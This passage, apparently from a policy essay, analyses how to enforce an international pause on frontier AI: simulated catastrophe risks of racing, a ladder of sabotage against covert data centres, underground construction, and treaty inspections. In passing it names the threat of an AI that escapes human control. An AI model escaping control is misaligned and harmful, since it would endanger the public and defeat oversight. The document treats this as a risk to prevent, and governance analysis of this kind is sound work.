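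Gan's model relies on resuming development as the response to a violation because this doesn't require the violator's cooperation. Resuming only keeps the violator from gaining a lead, which is useful if the fear is domination by a rival, but it doesn't stop the covert project. If the danger is an AI that escapes control or helps somebody release a pathogen, a second country racing to build such an AI makes matters worse. In Gan's simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when both countries race and 2.3 percent when both keep to the 36-month pause.

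Those figures also weaken the threat to resume. A leader that faced an 80 percent risk from racing might prefer to keep waiting even after catching its rival, and the rival would know this. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, the threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly. Cooperation can then be sustained from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

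Sabotage could stop the run. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that major powers already live under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that bids for dominance through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project. They describe a ladder of escalation from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. They expect physical strikes would usually be unnecessary, and want each side to make its ladder known in advance so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war.

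The argument is more convincing for large, known projects than for hidden ones. Rivals can study a well-known data centre for years and have an attack ready, but they may have to begin that work on the day they find a covert cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to provide cover for an attack, but the same unpredictability makes it hard for a quiet attacker to tell from outside whether the attack has worked. Even destroying the cluster may only delay a violator that has stored a checkpoint elsewhere.

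Iranian drone strikes on 1 March 2026 damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. The strikes cut power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Amazon's sites were in known locations, and Iran was already in a conflict. Striking a building in China or the United States because it looked suspicious would be a different kind of decision, and governments would be right to take their time over it.

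A violator could try to protect itself by building underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre, and adds several years for a very large one. The delay would restore some of the warning time lost to faster training if others noticed the digging.

Threatening sabotage may be more useful than carrying it out. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat to demand inspections, which would let them spare data centres that only serve ordinary customers. Governments could also authorise inspections more quickly than any other response. For the 93-day project, inspections would have to begin while the violator was still installing chips, when there would be no training to prove. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make early action easier because it bans any unregistered cluster above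 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would only have to show that the chips were there, and the parties could agree beforehand that an unregistered cluster was reason enough to switch it off.
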